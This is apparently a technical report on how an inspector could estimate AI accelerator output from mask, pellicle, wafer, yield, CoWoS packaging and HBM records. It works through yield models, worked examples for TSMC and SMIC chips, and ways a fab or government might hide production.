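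Suppose records showed that a fab had used up 20 pellicles on one EUV layer of an AI chip. If each lasted three days to a week of continuous production, the 20 would account for 90,000 to 210,000 wafers. If they were made of the shortest-lived material in the table, they would account for only 16,000.

The true number could be below even the low figure. Semiconductor Engineering describes replacing pellicles after cleaning or inspection as routine, so a fab may discard some long before they wear out. The upper figure is more useful, provided the inspector has found every pellicle and knows a pellicle's maximum lifespan.

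Records for several layers could improve the estimate. If there were pellicle records for 20 EUV layers of a 3-nanometer chip, and each layer's estimate had an independent error of 30 percent, the average would have an error of about 7 percent. But the errors would probably be correlated, because a fab is likely to use the same type of pellicle and the same replacement schedule on many layers.

DUV pellicles last much longer, so they reveal less about wafer output, but they do fail. Semiconductor Digest's *Haze and sun for mask symposium* reports that light damage to pellicles was once the leading cause of returns of 193-nanometer masks. If an outside mask shop handled the returns, its service records could show that a fab was still using a design years after it claimed to have stopped.

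### What duplicate masks reveal

Orders for duplicate masks can also narrow the estimate of how many wafers a fab made. Suppose a fab bought four copies of one EUV mask, each able to print 100,000 to 200,000 wafers. If all four wore out, the fab made 400,000 to 800,000 wafers. But fabs also buy copies to keep scanners running during cleaning, or to print the same layer on several scanners at once. If two of the four were barely used, the range falls to 200,000 to 400,000. The order alone therefore sets an upper limit of 800,000 wafers but no useful minimum.

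For AI chips made entirely with DUV, mask orders are even weaker evidence of output. One set could print 100,000 wafers without wearing out, so the fab might place the same order for a small trial as for several years of production. Cleaning records would help a little. At Inotera's targets of 20,000 to 70,000 wafers per cleaning, five haze cleanings would suggest 100,000 to 350,000 wafers, but a fab could clean its masks early or store them in drier air.

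### Hiding a mask or avoiding pellicles

A complete mask set is a stack of about a hundred small plates, so it is much easier to destroy than a reactor core. A fab could do it in minutes and might have an innocent explanation, since fabs normally discard worn masks. A chipmaker with its own mask shop could also write a second set from the archived pattern, use it for undeclared wafers and show inspectors the lightly used originals. Making the copies would require blank plates and time on the writing machine, so the mask shop's records might expose them unless someone had altered those too.

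Many EUV masks leave no pellicle record because they are used without pellicles. Pellicles absorb light, which slows production. Micron goes without them and relies on extra cleaning and duplicate masks. In 2025 Chen cited reports that EUV users generally do the same. Large AI dies are a likely exception. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, argues in the Semiconductor Engineering discussion that the maker of an 800-square-millimeter graphics chip would probably want a pellicle, because a single defect can ruin the die. Memory chips, by contrast, have spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

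If TSMC uses more pellicles, outside suppliers may not be able to count them. Semiconductor Engineering reports that TSMC is converting an old fab to make its own pellicle membranes. TSMC could then hold the records for the pattern, the mask, the pellicle and the wafers.

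## How does a count of wafers become a count of usable AI accelerators?

Photomasks and purchase records can at best show how many wafers a fab made of a particular chip. The same number of wafers can still lead to very different numbers of accelerators. In the two cases worked through below, 10,000 wafers become about 400,000 accelerators in one fab and fewer than 90,000 in the other. The conversion uses the later steps of the formula given earlier for scanner exposures, with binning as a separate factor:

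accelerators = W × d × y × b ÷ k × p

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | Finished wafers |
| d | Candidate dies that fit on each wafer |
| y | Die yield, the share of candidate dies that work, including those that work only with some parts switched off |
| b | Share of working dies that pass binning for the accelerator |
| k | Logic dies in each accelerator |
| p | Packaging yield, the share of packages that survive assembly |

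W must count only finished wafers, because a fab scraps some wafers that break or go through the wrong process step. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) calls these line yield losses and treats them separately from die yield. An inspector who counted purchases of blank wafers would need to subtract the scrapped ones to get W.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use the standard formula for candidate dies:

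d = π(w ÷ 2)² ÷ a − πw ÷ √(2a)

Here w is the wafer's diameter and a is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, about the size of the one in Nvidia's H100,

d = 70,686 ÷ 800 − 942.5 ÷ 40 = 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8

so 64 whole dies fit. The round edge wastes more of the wafer when the dies are large. It costs 27 percent of the theoretical number here, but only 11 percent for a phone processor of 137 square millimeters.

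Epoch AI's methodology for estimating AI chip components also leaves out the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer, which reduces the figure to 61. An inspector with one finished wafer could count the dies on it, so this is one of the easiest factors to establish.

### Why large dies fail more often

A defect is any physical fault that makes a circuit fail, such as a particle that connects two wires. Defect density, D₀, is the average number of defects per square centimeter. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the yield is

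y = e^(−D₀a)

with a in square centimeters. This is the Poisson model. Leachman finds it accurate for small dies but too pessimistic for large ones, because real defects tend to cluster. Several defects in the same die still ruin only one die. In a teaching example from UMBC's *Economics*, a wafer with 22 chips has 12 good ones if the defects are spread out and 17 if they are clustered.

The negative binomial model allows for this:

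y = (1 + D₀a ÷ c)^(−c)

The clustering parameter, c, is low when defects cluster strongly. Above about 10, the result is almost the same as the Poisson model's.

The table below applies both models to four die sizes at two defect densities. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* gives the lower density, 0.09, for TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2019, three quarters after volume production began. The higher density, 0.26, follows from the 70 percent yield that an example in Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia assumes for a Huawei phone processor. The clustered columns use c = 2, the strongest clustering that Du and colleagues assume for a 28-nanometer process.

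| Die area (mm²) | Candidate dies | Poisson, D₀ = 0.09 | Clustered, D₀ = 0.09 | Poisson, D₀ = 0.26 | Clustered, D₀ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 (Huawei phone processor) | 439 | 88% | 89% | 70% | 72% |
| 400 (Huawei Ascend 950) | 137 | 70% | 72% | 35% | 43% |
| 665 (Huawei Ascend 910C) | 76 | 55% | 59% | 18% | 29% |
| 800 (Nvidia H100) | 61 | 49% | 54% | 12% | 24% |

The choice of yield model hardly affects the estimate for the phone processor, but at the higher defect density it changes the estimate for the largest die by a factor of two. Errors in the defect density also matter more as dies grow. Under the Poisson model, an error of 0.05 defects per square centimeter changes the estimated yield of the phone processor by about 7 percent. The same error makes the estimate for the 800-square-millimeter die either 33 percent too low or 49 percent too high. An outsider's yield estimates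 are therefore least reliable for the large dies used in AI accelerators.

Defect density also falls as a process matures, so an inspector needs a figure for the right year as well as the right process. This is why TSMC compares its processes at the same stage of development. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, the company's 2-nanometer process had a lower defect density two quarters before mass production than its three predecessors had at that point.

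DUV production of advanced chips is likely to have more defects because it needs more steps. Leachman explains that a wafer's total defect density is the sum of the densities of its layers. If each exposure contributed equally, a 7-nanometer wafer made with 116 exposures would have a total 45 percent higher than one made with 80, the two ends of the range estimated earlier. The American Enterprise Institute report on lithography puts yields on SMIC's 5-nanometer DUV process as low as 20 percent.

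Both formulas account only for random defects. Dies can also fail in groups, for example near the edge of a wafer, where films are often uneven. Leachman analyzes data from 755 wafers with an average die yield of 43.1 percent. Random defects alone would have left 51.8 percent of the dies working, so an inspector who knew only the defect density would have overestimated output by a fifth.

### When a defective die still counts

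AI dies contain many copies of the same calculating unit, so the manufacturer can switch off faulty copies and still sell the die. The die in Nvidia's H100 has 144 such units, but the main version uses only 132, so a die with a few faulty units can still be sold as a normal H100.

Switching off defective units can raise the yield a great deal. Suppose half the area of an 800-square-millimeter die consists of units that the manufacturer can switch off, and a defect anywhere else ruins the die. Under the Poisson model, the yield would rise from 49 to 70 percent at a defect density of 0.09, and from 12 to 35 percent at 0.26. The one-half figure is an assumption, but an inspector who made no such allowance would underestimate output.

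Switching off one unit removes a larger share of a die's computing power when the die has fewer units. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 24 main calculating cores on each Ascend 910 die, so losing one removes about 4 percent of the die's main computing power, compared with 0.7 percent on a die with 144 units.

A defect-free die can still miss its specification because transistors vary slightly across a wafer. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* uses the term parametric yield for the share of dies that meet their performance targets despite this variation. The seller sets those targets, so more dies pass if it lowers the required speed or accepts higher power consumption.

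*Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) reports test results for a particle detector chip made on an old, well-understood 130-nanometer process. Testers put 85.88 percent of the dies in the top grade. Accepting dies with minor faults in some input channels raised the total to 89.94 percent, which increased the number of usable chips by about 5 percent. The effect could be much larger for an AI die, and a government short of accelerators would have good reason to accept weaker ones.

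Binning can also make published yields hard to interpret, because a figure may count only perfect dies or every die the company can sell. In the second case, multiplying by b would count the binning losses twice.

### Losses in packaging

The packaging plant can lose good dies too. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that each attachment in a package succeeds 99 percent of the time. The Ascend 910C contains two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so at that rate about 90 percent of the packages would survive all ten attachments.

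Reported figures for the 910C are lower. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* gives roughly 75 percent, citing industry sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. These figures imply that each of the ten attachments succeeds 97 to 98 percent of the time, so a small change in that rate has a large effect on the total.

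When packaging fails, the plant cannot recover the logic dies or the memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that these failures add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, an accelerator with two large dies. The estimate ranges from $420 to $1,700, so outsiders are unsure of packaging losses even for a leading commercial product.

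### From accelerators to computing power

Accelerators differ so much in computing power that a count of them is a poor measure of the total. A common unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second, and multiplying by the number of chips. The 910C does not support the 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit rates instead. Wccftech reports that the 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100 performs 989 trillion, which would make a 910C about 0.81 H100-equivalents.

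The table divides this by the area of logic silicon. All the areas are approximate.

| Accelerator | Logic silicon (mm²) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 800 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia B100 | 1,600 | 1.77 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,330 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 800 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The H20 is the hardest case for an inspector. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes it as a downgraded chip from the H100's generation that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Wafers of similar silicon can yield nearly seven times as much computing power when made into H100s as when made into H20s.

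Power limits also affect how much computing power a wafer provides. SemiAnalysis explains that Nvidia ran the B100 below its potential so that it would fit into existing 700-watt systems. As a result, it had twice the silicon of the previous generation but only 77 percent more computing power. An accelerator's owner may be able to raise such a limit later, increasing computing power without new production.

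H100-equivalents also leave out memory, networking and software, all of which affect how much useful work a chip does. An agreement that limited peak operations could use the unit directly, but one about a particular kind of AI work might need another measure.

### Ten thousand wafers in two fabs

Suppose one fab finishes 10,000 wafers of H100-type dies on a mature TSMC process, and another finishes 10,000 wafers of Ascend 910C dies on SMIC's 7-nanometer DUV process.

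For the first fab, Epoch AI's component methodology gives typical die yields of 50 to 85 percent on advanced processes, with larger dies yielding less. It gives packaging yields of 95 to 99 percent for this type of accelerator. The calculation below uses the midpoints.

Yields at SMIC are less certain. Morgan Stanley put them at about 30 percent in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, and so did Mizuho. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite a *Financial Times* report of nearly 40 percent. An earlier report gave 20 percent for the single-die 910B, though Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, doubted that the total yield was that low. The calculation uses 30 percent, with a range of 20 to 40.

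The share passing binning is 100 percent in both cases, on the assumption that the published yields count every die the company can sell.

| Step | Mature TSMC process | 7 nm DUV process |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidate dies | 610,000 | 760,000 |
| Die yield | 67.5% (50–85%) | 30% (20–40%) |
| Good dies | 412,000 | 228,000 |
| Logic dies per accelerator | 1 | 2 |
| Packaging yield | 97% (95–99%) | 77.5% (75–80%) |
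| Accelerators | 399,000 (290,000–513,000) | 88,000 (57,000–122,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 399,000 (290,000–513,000) | 71,000 (46,000–98,000) |

The DUV fab gets more candidate dies because its dies are smaller, but it ends up with less than a quarter as many accelerators and less than a fifth of the computing power.

The result also depends heavily on the date. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield to reach 70 percent by 2027. At that yield, the same 10,000 wafers would give 206,000 accelerators, more than twice as many.

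The result also depends on which losses a yield figure covers. The reported 40 percent was for the 910C, a finished package, so it might already include packaging losses. If so, 10,000 wafers would give 152,000 accelerators, well above the top of the range in the table.

### Which error matters most

When factors are multiplied or divided and their errors are independent, the relative errors combine as

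r = √(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + …)

Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. In the next table, each error is half the width of the range above, except for binning, where it is the 5 percent from the detector chip, which is probably too small. The last column lists the records that would help most.

| Factor | Mature TSMC process | 7 nm DUV process | Record that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
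| Candidate dies per wafer | 3% | 3% | Wafer map |
| Die yield | 26% | 33% | Wafer maps and test logs |
| Share passing binning | 5% | 5% | Test logs and grading rules |
| Logic dies per accelerator | 0% | 0% | One opened accelerator |
| Packaging yield | 2% | 3% | Packaging plant's scrap reports |
| Combined | 27% | 34% | |

Die yield accounts for nearly all the error in both cases, so a better wafer count alone would do little to improve the estimate. The photoresist balance described earlier could give a year's wafer count to within about 11 percent if the fab's recipes survived. Adding that error to the mature case raises the total error from 27 to 29 percent, so a perfect wafer count would reduce it by only two percentage points. If test logs and wafer maps instead reduced the error from yield and binning to 2 percent, the total would fall from 29 to about 12 percent.

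The rule is only approximate when errors are this large. Du and colleagues instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a defect density and a clustering parameter from their likely ranges and calculates the number of good dies each time. Epoch AI does something similar with its yield assumptions. The simulation produces a full range of possible outputs, which is reliable only if the input ranges are.

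The errors may not be independent either. A dirty process ruins more dies and leaves more faulty units on the dies that still work, so an inspector who underestimated the defect density would probably get die yield and binning wrong in the same direction. Combining the estimates for thirteen reactors improved accuracy because their errors partly canceled. A longer production record won't necessarily help in the same way, because an inspector who applied the same mistaken yield to ten years of production would repeat the error every year.

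### What the test records contain

A wafer map shows which dies on a wafer passed and which failed. With a complete set of maps, an inspector could count the good dies without a yield model. A sample of the maps would give a useful average if the fab did not choose it. Leachman's data include a long tail of unusually bad wafers, so maps from a few dozen good wafers could give a misleading average.

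An inspector could also estimate an AI chip's yield from maps of a different chip. Leachman describes a method called windowing, in which an engineer treats two neighboring dies as one die of twice the area and counts the pair as good only if both work. Repeating this with larger groups shows how yield falls with area. Six of the phone processors in the table above cover about 820 square millimeters, roughly the area of one H100 die. If a manufacturer handed over its maps for the phone processor but claimed to have lost those for an AI chip of that size, the share of six-die groups with no failures would give a rough yield for the AI chip. The inspector would not have to guess c, because the map reflects any clustering. The estimate would leave out AI dies that the manufacturer rescued by switching off faulty units.

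Test logs are more informative because they can record each die's speed, power consumption and faulty units. An inspector could use these measurements to count the dies that met the seller's cut-off and those that would have met a looser one. The inspector would also need the dated grading rules, since a log that lists only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show whether the standard changed.

Scrap reports cover losses elsewhere, including broken wafers in the fab and failed packages at the packaging plant. Someone hiding accelerators would most want to exaggerate these losses, so the inspector would ideally compare the reports with the scrap itself or with a recycler's receipts.

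### Delays and stored dies

The chain gives the number of accelerators that a batch of wafers should eventually produce, which may differ from the number finished by a given date. A logic wafer takes weeks or months to make. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes it about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the accelerator ships. The dies enter packaging about 8 weeks before shipment. For Huawei, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished accelerator.

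If a fab finishes 10,000 wafers a month and their dies take 10 weeks to become accelerators, about 23,000 wafers' worth of dies are in progress at any time. That is 19 percent of a year's production but only 2 percent of 10 years'. The delay also matters when output is growing. If a company doubles its output every year, matching wafers to the accelerators shipped in the same month, instead of 10 weeks later, would cause an error of about 14 percent.

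Stock can last much longer than the normal delay. To allow for it, an inspector would calculate

dies sent to packaging = good dies made + opening stock − closing stock − dies scrapped in storage

and then do the same for finished accelerators. Neither stock is necessarily small. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 accelerators in inventory at the end of 2025, equal to 16 percent of the number of AI chips it sold that year. When American export restrictions stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off an inventory that Epoch AI puts at 600,000 to 700,000 units. A tally of sales would have missed them, but they were real accelerators, and the wafer records would have included them.

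Dies can also sit unpackaged if another component is scarce. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe how Huawei built up a "die bank" from TSMC and expected SMIC to make more dies than the available memory could support. A fab's wafer output in one year may therefore be a poor guide to how many accelerators its customer finished that year.

A hidden stock of dies would be hard to find. The 228,000 good dies in the DUV example would weigh about 270 kilograms as bare silicon of standard thickness and would fit in a small storeroom.

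## Do packaging and memory records measure AI accelerator output better than wafer records do?

Bare dies can't do AI work until a packaging plant joins them to memory, so packaging is a useful place to count accelerators. A leading-edge fab makes wafers for phones and laptops as well as AI, but the lines that attach HBM to logic dies work mostly on AI accelerators. An inspector who counts there has much less other production to subtract. Because only working dies reach the packaging line, the inspector also doesn't have to estimate die yield, which causes nearly all the error in converting wafers to accelerators.

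### How CoWoS joins logic to memory

HBM consists of stacked memory dies. Each stack exchanges data with the logic die through thousands of wires, which are too fine and closely packed for an ordinary circuit board. CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) puts these wires on an interposer, which in the original version is a thin piece of silicon, usually without transistors.

The plant makes many interposers on one 300-millimeter wafer. It bonds logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto each interposer with tiny metal bumps. It then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. TSMC's product page, *CoWoS*, describes two newer versions. One replaces the silicon with polymer and copper, and the other embeds small silicon bridges in a molded base, which allows a larger interposer.

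The designer of an accelerator fixes the number of HBM stacks and the size of the interposer when laying out the package. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC mulls massive 1000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives eight stacks for both Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI300X. An inspector can therefore estimate output in two ways:

accelerators = H ÷ h × p

accelerators = C × n × p

H is the number of HBM stacks that entered packaging, h is the number of stacks in each accelerator, C is the number of packaging wafers, n is the number of packages that fit on one wafer, and p is the packaging yield.

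n depends heavily on the accelerator model. TSMC gives a maximum of about 2,700 square millimeters for a silicon interposer. If packages of that size were square, 16 would fit on a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, TSMC now mass-produces packages of about 4,700 square millimeters with up to 12 HBM stacks. Only nine square packages of that size would fit. Ten thousand packaging wafers could hold 160,000 accelerators of the first size or 90,000 of the second, before packaging losses.

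### Epoch AI's balance of parts and chips

Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip components, released in 2026, is the most complete public attempt to use these measures. It covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI accelerators, in 2024 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of three components and how much of it the four companies' chips required.

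Epoch AI estimates logic wafer output by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000. Epoch AI then divides the wafer count by TSMC's share of advanced production, about 90 percent, to estimate the world total.

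TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of capacity at the end of each year. These give 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes capacity grew linearly between those dates. The result is an estimate of capacity, so it includes any production lines that stood idle.

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. For example, if a company earned $2 billion from HBM in a quarter and held a fifth of the market, the whole market would be $10 billion. The revenue figures come mainly from what SK hynix and Micron tell investors, and the market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. The quarterly estimates add up to about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, in line with Micron's estimates of the annual market. This match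 is weak evidence of accuracy because Epoch AI used the annual estimates to check and adjust its quarterly ones.

The demand side starts from Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip sales. It assigns each chip's parts to the earlier quarter when factories probably used them, and adds unsold chips. It then calculates how many logic wafers, packaging wafers and dollars of HBM those chips needed, including parts lost in failed packages. An inspector would do the reverse and estimate accelerators from parts. But if the sales figures implied more memory than the world made, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

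### How well do the estimates agree?

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made its own estimate of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer shipments. Epoch AI's is higher in every quarter of 2025:

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |
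| Year | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 | 8% |

The errors probably share a cause, because random errors would sometimes have made Epoch AI's figure the lower one. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed wafer price of $20,000 may be too low for some quarters. Prices have become harder to track since then. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometer prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026. If it does, an analyst who keeps using the old price will count up to 15 percent too many wafers.

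Estimates of packaging use agree closely for some companies and poorly for others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google that year, their estimates are 51,000 and 70,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, helped make for other customers.

Analysts may draw on the same reports, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence that their estimates are right. The website SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures behind Epoch AI's CoWoS total, and Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares as confirmation of its own. No one outside TSMC can check either source's estimates against the number of wafers that went through the line.

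### Why AI's share of production matters

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers.

The difference matters most when an inspector finds AI production by subtracting everything else from a total. If the figure for everything else is exact, then

error in AI output = error in the total ÷ AI's share of the total

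A 3 percent error in the number of advanced wafers therefore equals 25 percent of AI chip output (3 ÷ 0.12). The same error in packaging equals about 3.3 percent (3 ÷ 0.9).

Epoch AI's total was 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers, so 3 percent is about 100,000. At the yields used earlier for a mature TSMC process, those could supply around 2 million accelerators with two large logic dies each. Three percent of the roughly 600,000 CoWoS wafers is 18,000, enough for about 280,000 accelerators at 16 to a wafer. A company could therefore hide far more AI chips among its other products in the logic fab than in the packaging plant.

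In practice, outsiders know neither total to within 3 percent. The two annual 3-nanometer estimates differ by 8 percent. If the total for all advanced wafers were equally uncertain, the uncertainty would equal two-thirds of AI chip output. The packaging total would have to be wrong by 60 percent to create as much uncertainty.

Epoch AI's later, more detailed method gives somewhat lower shares for 2025, at about 90 percent of HBM, 87 percent of CoWoS and 10 percent of advanced logic. The logic share is lower because the later version compares the chips with a larger total of wafers, not because Epoch AI found far fewer AI chips. The first version assumed that fabs finished logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator shipped, so its total included many wafers from 2024, when production was lower. The later version assumes 10 weeks.

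The gap between wafer and packaging records as measures of AI accelerator output is also narrowing. In 2025 most AI accelerators used TSMC's 5-nanometer family of processes, but the main designers are now moving to 3 nanometers. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

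| Component | AI's share | A 3% error in the total, as a share of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers, 2025 | 12% | 25% |
| CoWoS and HBM, 2025 | 90% | 3.3% |
| TSMC 3 nm wafers, 2026 (forecast) | 60% | 5% |
| TSMC 3 nm wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 3.5% |

The last two rows make the wafer count look slightly more informative than it is, because Chiam and colleagues' shares include networking chips and the ordinary processors that work alongside accelerators. But by 2027, a total for 3-nanometer wafers could be nearly as informative as one for packaging, apart from die yield. For 2025 and earlier, packaging and memory records still measure accelerator output much better.

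### What the leftover parts can reveal

Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' estimated use of HBM from the total supply and labels the remainder "Other". In the last quarter of 2024, the remainder was $2.65 billion, or 36 percent of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers that December, just before American export controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, about half to two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the remainder fell to 15 percent of supply.

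This result is encouraging for a material balance because a large purchase by companies outside the dataset left a visible gap. But analysts already knew about the stockpiling. Without that knowledge, they could have attributed the gap to a modeling error, unsold stock or ordinary purchases by smaller designers.

The CoWoS remainder is harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 58.5 percent of the supply, which implies a total of about 644,000. The four designers used 87 percent, leaving 84,000 wafers. At 16 packages per wafer, that is enough for about 1.3 million accelerators, similar to the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for worldwide. Much of the remainder was probably idle capacity or chips for companies such as Microsoft and Meta, which Epoch AI doesn't track. An inspector would need the packaging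 plant's customer list to rule out anything else.

Errors in the sales estimates also cause errors in the remainder. When Epoch AI lowered its assumption about Broadcom's profit margins, its estimate of the number of Google accelerators rose by about 5 percent and that of their total computing power by 36 percent, because the revised model contained more of the newer chips. Epoch AI has more confidence in annual totals than in quarterly ones because a mistake about when a factory used a part puts the part in the wrong quarter but usually still in the right year.

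### From memory stacks to a ceiling on accelerators

Samsung's December shipment can serve as an example of how to turn stacks into a limit on output. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so

7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000

accelerators at most. Packaging losses reduce this further. At the packaging yields of 75 to 80 percent reported for the 910C, the same stacks would give only 656,000 to 700,000 working accelerators. Patel and colleagues apparently made no such allowance when they calculated that China's 13 million foreign stacks were sufficient for 1.6 million 910Cs, since 13 million divided by eight is already 1.6 million.

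The ceiling also depends on the chip model. The older Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so the same 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million 910Bs. Knowing the HBM generation helps narrow down the model, because a package designed for one generation may not accept another. For example, Epoch AI expects Huawei to put its remaining Samsung stacks into 910Cs because those stacks don't suit the newer Ascend 950DT.

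A record of memory in gigabytes or dollars is less useful than a count of stacks. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes and an H200 carries 141, so a shipment with enough memory for 1 million H200s could instead supply 1.76 million H100s. Nvidia reports sales of the two together, and Epoch AI has to estimate when customers switched from one to the other. An inspector with purchase invoices could avoid much of this problem. According to Epoch AI, HBM accounted for 63 percent of component spending on AI chips by the end of 2025, so buyers and sellers have a strong financial reason to count the stacks correctly.

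### Accelerators that an HBM or CoWoS count would miss

Some accelerators don't use HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, and that half of them will be 950PRs. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory, so a count based on HBM alone would miss about 750,000 accelerators. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers, but a government might accept these limitations to avoid an HBM count.

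Accelerators can also bypass TSMC's packaging lines. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC has outsourced CoWoS work to the packaging companies ASE and Amkor, and that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. Some Google and Amazon accelerators use EMIB, Intel's competing method. The shortage of CoWoS capacity encourages these alternatives, and TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Counting only TSMC's packaging wafers was a reasonable approximation for 2025, but it will miss a growing number of accelerators unless inspectors also count packaging at other plants.

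HBM records have a different weakness, because companies can store the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's leftover Samsung memory from 2024 and stacks smuggled in during 2025 could still support 430,000 accelerators in 2026. As with stored dies, one year's deliveries may reveal little about that year's output, but a longer record with a known opening stock still gives a ceiling on output over the period it covers.

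Memory can also cross a border recorded as something else. Patel and colleagues describe companies that supplied China with non-functional chips carrying HBM. Customs records would presumably list these shipments as finished chips instead of memory, so an inspector who relied on recorded HBM exports would set the ceiling too low.

New suppliers create a larger gap. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all the HBM in American accelerators, so three sets of sales records cover most of the supply. But China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, has begun to make HBM too. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they said was enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million would supply at most 250,000.

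CXMT's wafer purchases would not show how many HBM stacks it made. HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, and CXMT's capacity was already over 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025. An inspector trying to separate HBM from that total would face the same subtraction problem as in a logic fab. Records from the later steps, when a plant drills connections through the dies and stacks them, would be much more specific to HBM. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for those steps, so the records may not all be at CXMT.

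Packaging losses are a smaller concern, at least on mature lines. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC achieves yields above 98 percent even on its newest large packages, so an inspector who ignored the losses would overestimate output by only about 2 percent. At Huawei's reported yields, the overestimate would be 25 to 33 percent.

### Figures that a secret program would not publish

Even for TSMC, there is little evidence behind packaging estimates. Epoch AI's method assumes a capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000, or 30 percent more than the middle of that range. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its figure to "market chatter". If an analyst's packaging total were 30 percent too low, most of the advantage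 of AI's high share of packaging would disappear.

Packaging capacity would also be a poor measure of output if packaging lines had to wait for logic wafers. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that the CoWoS shortage was easing and that 3-nanometer wafers had become the tighter limit. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that both were in short supply by September, so the packaging lines were probably still close to full.

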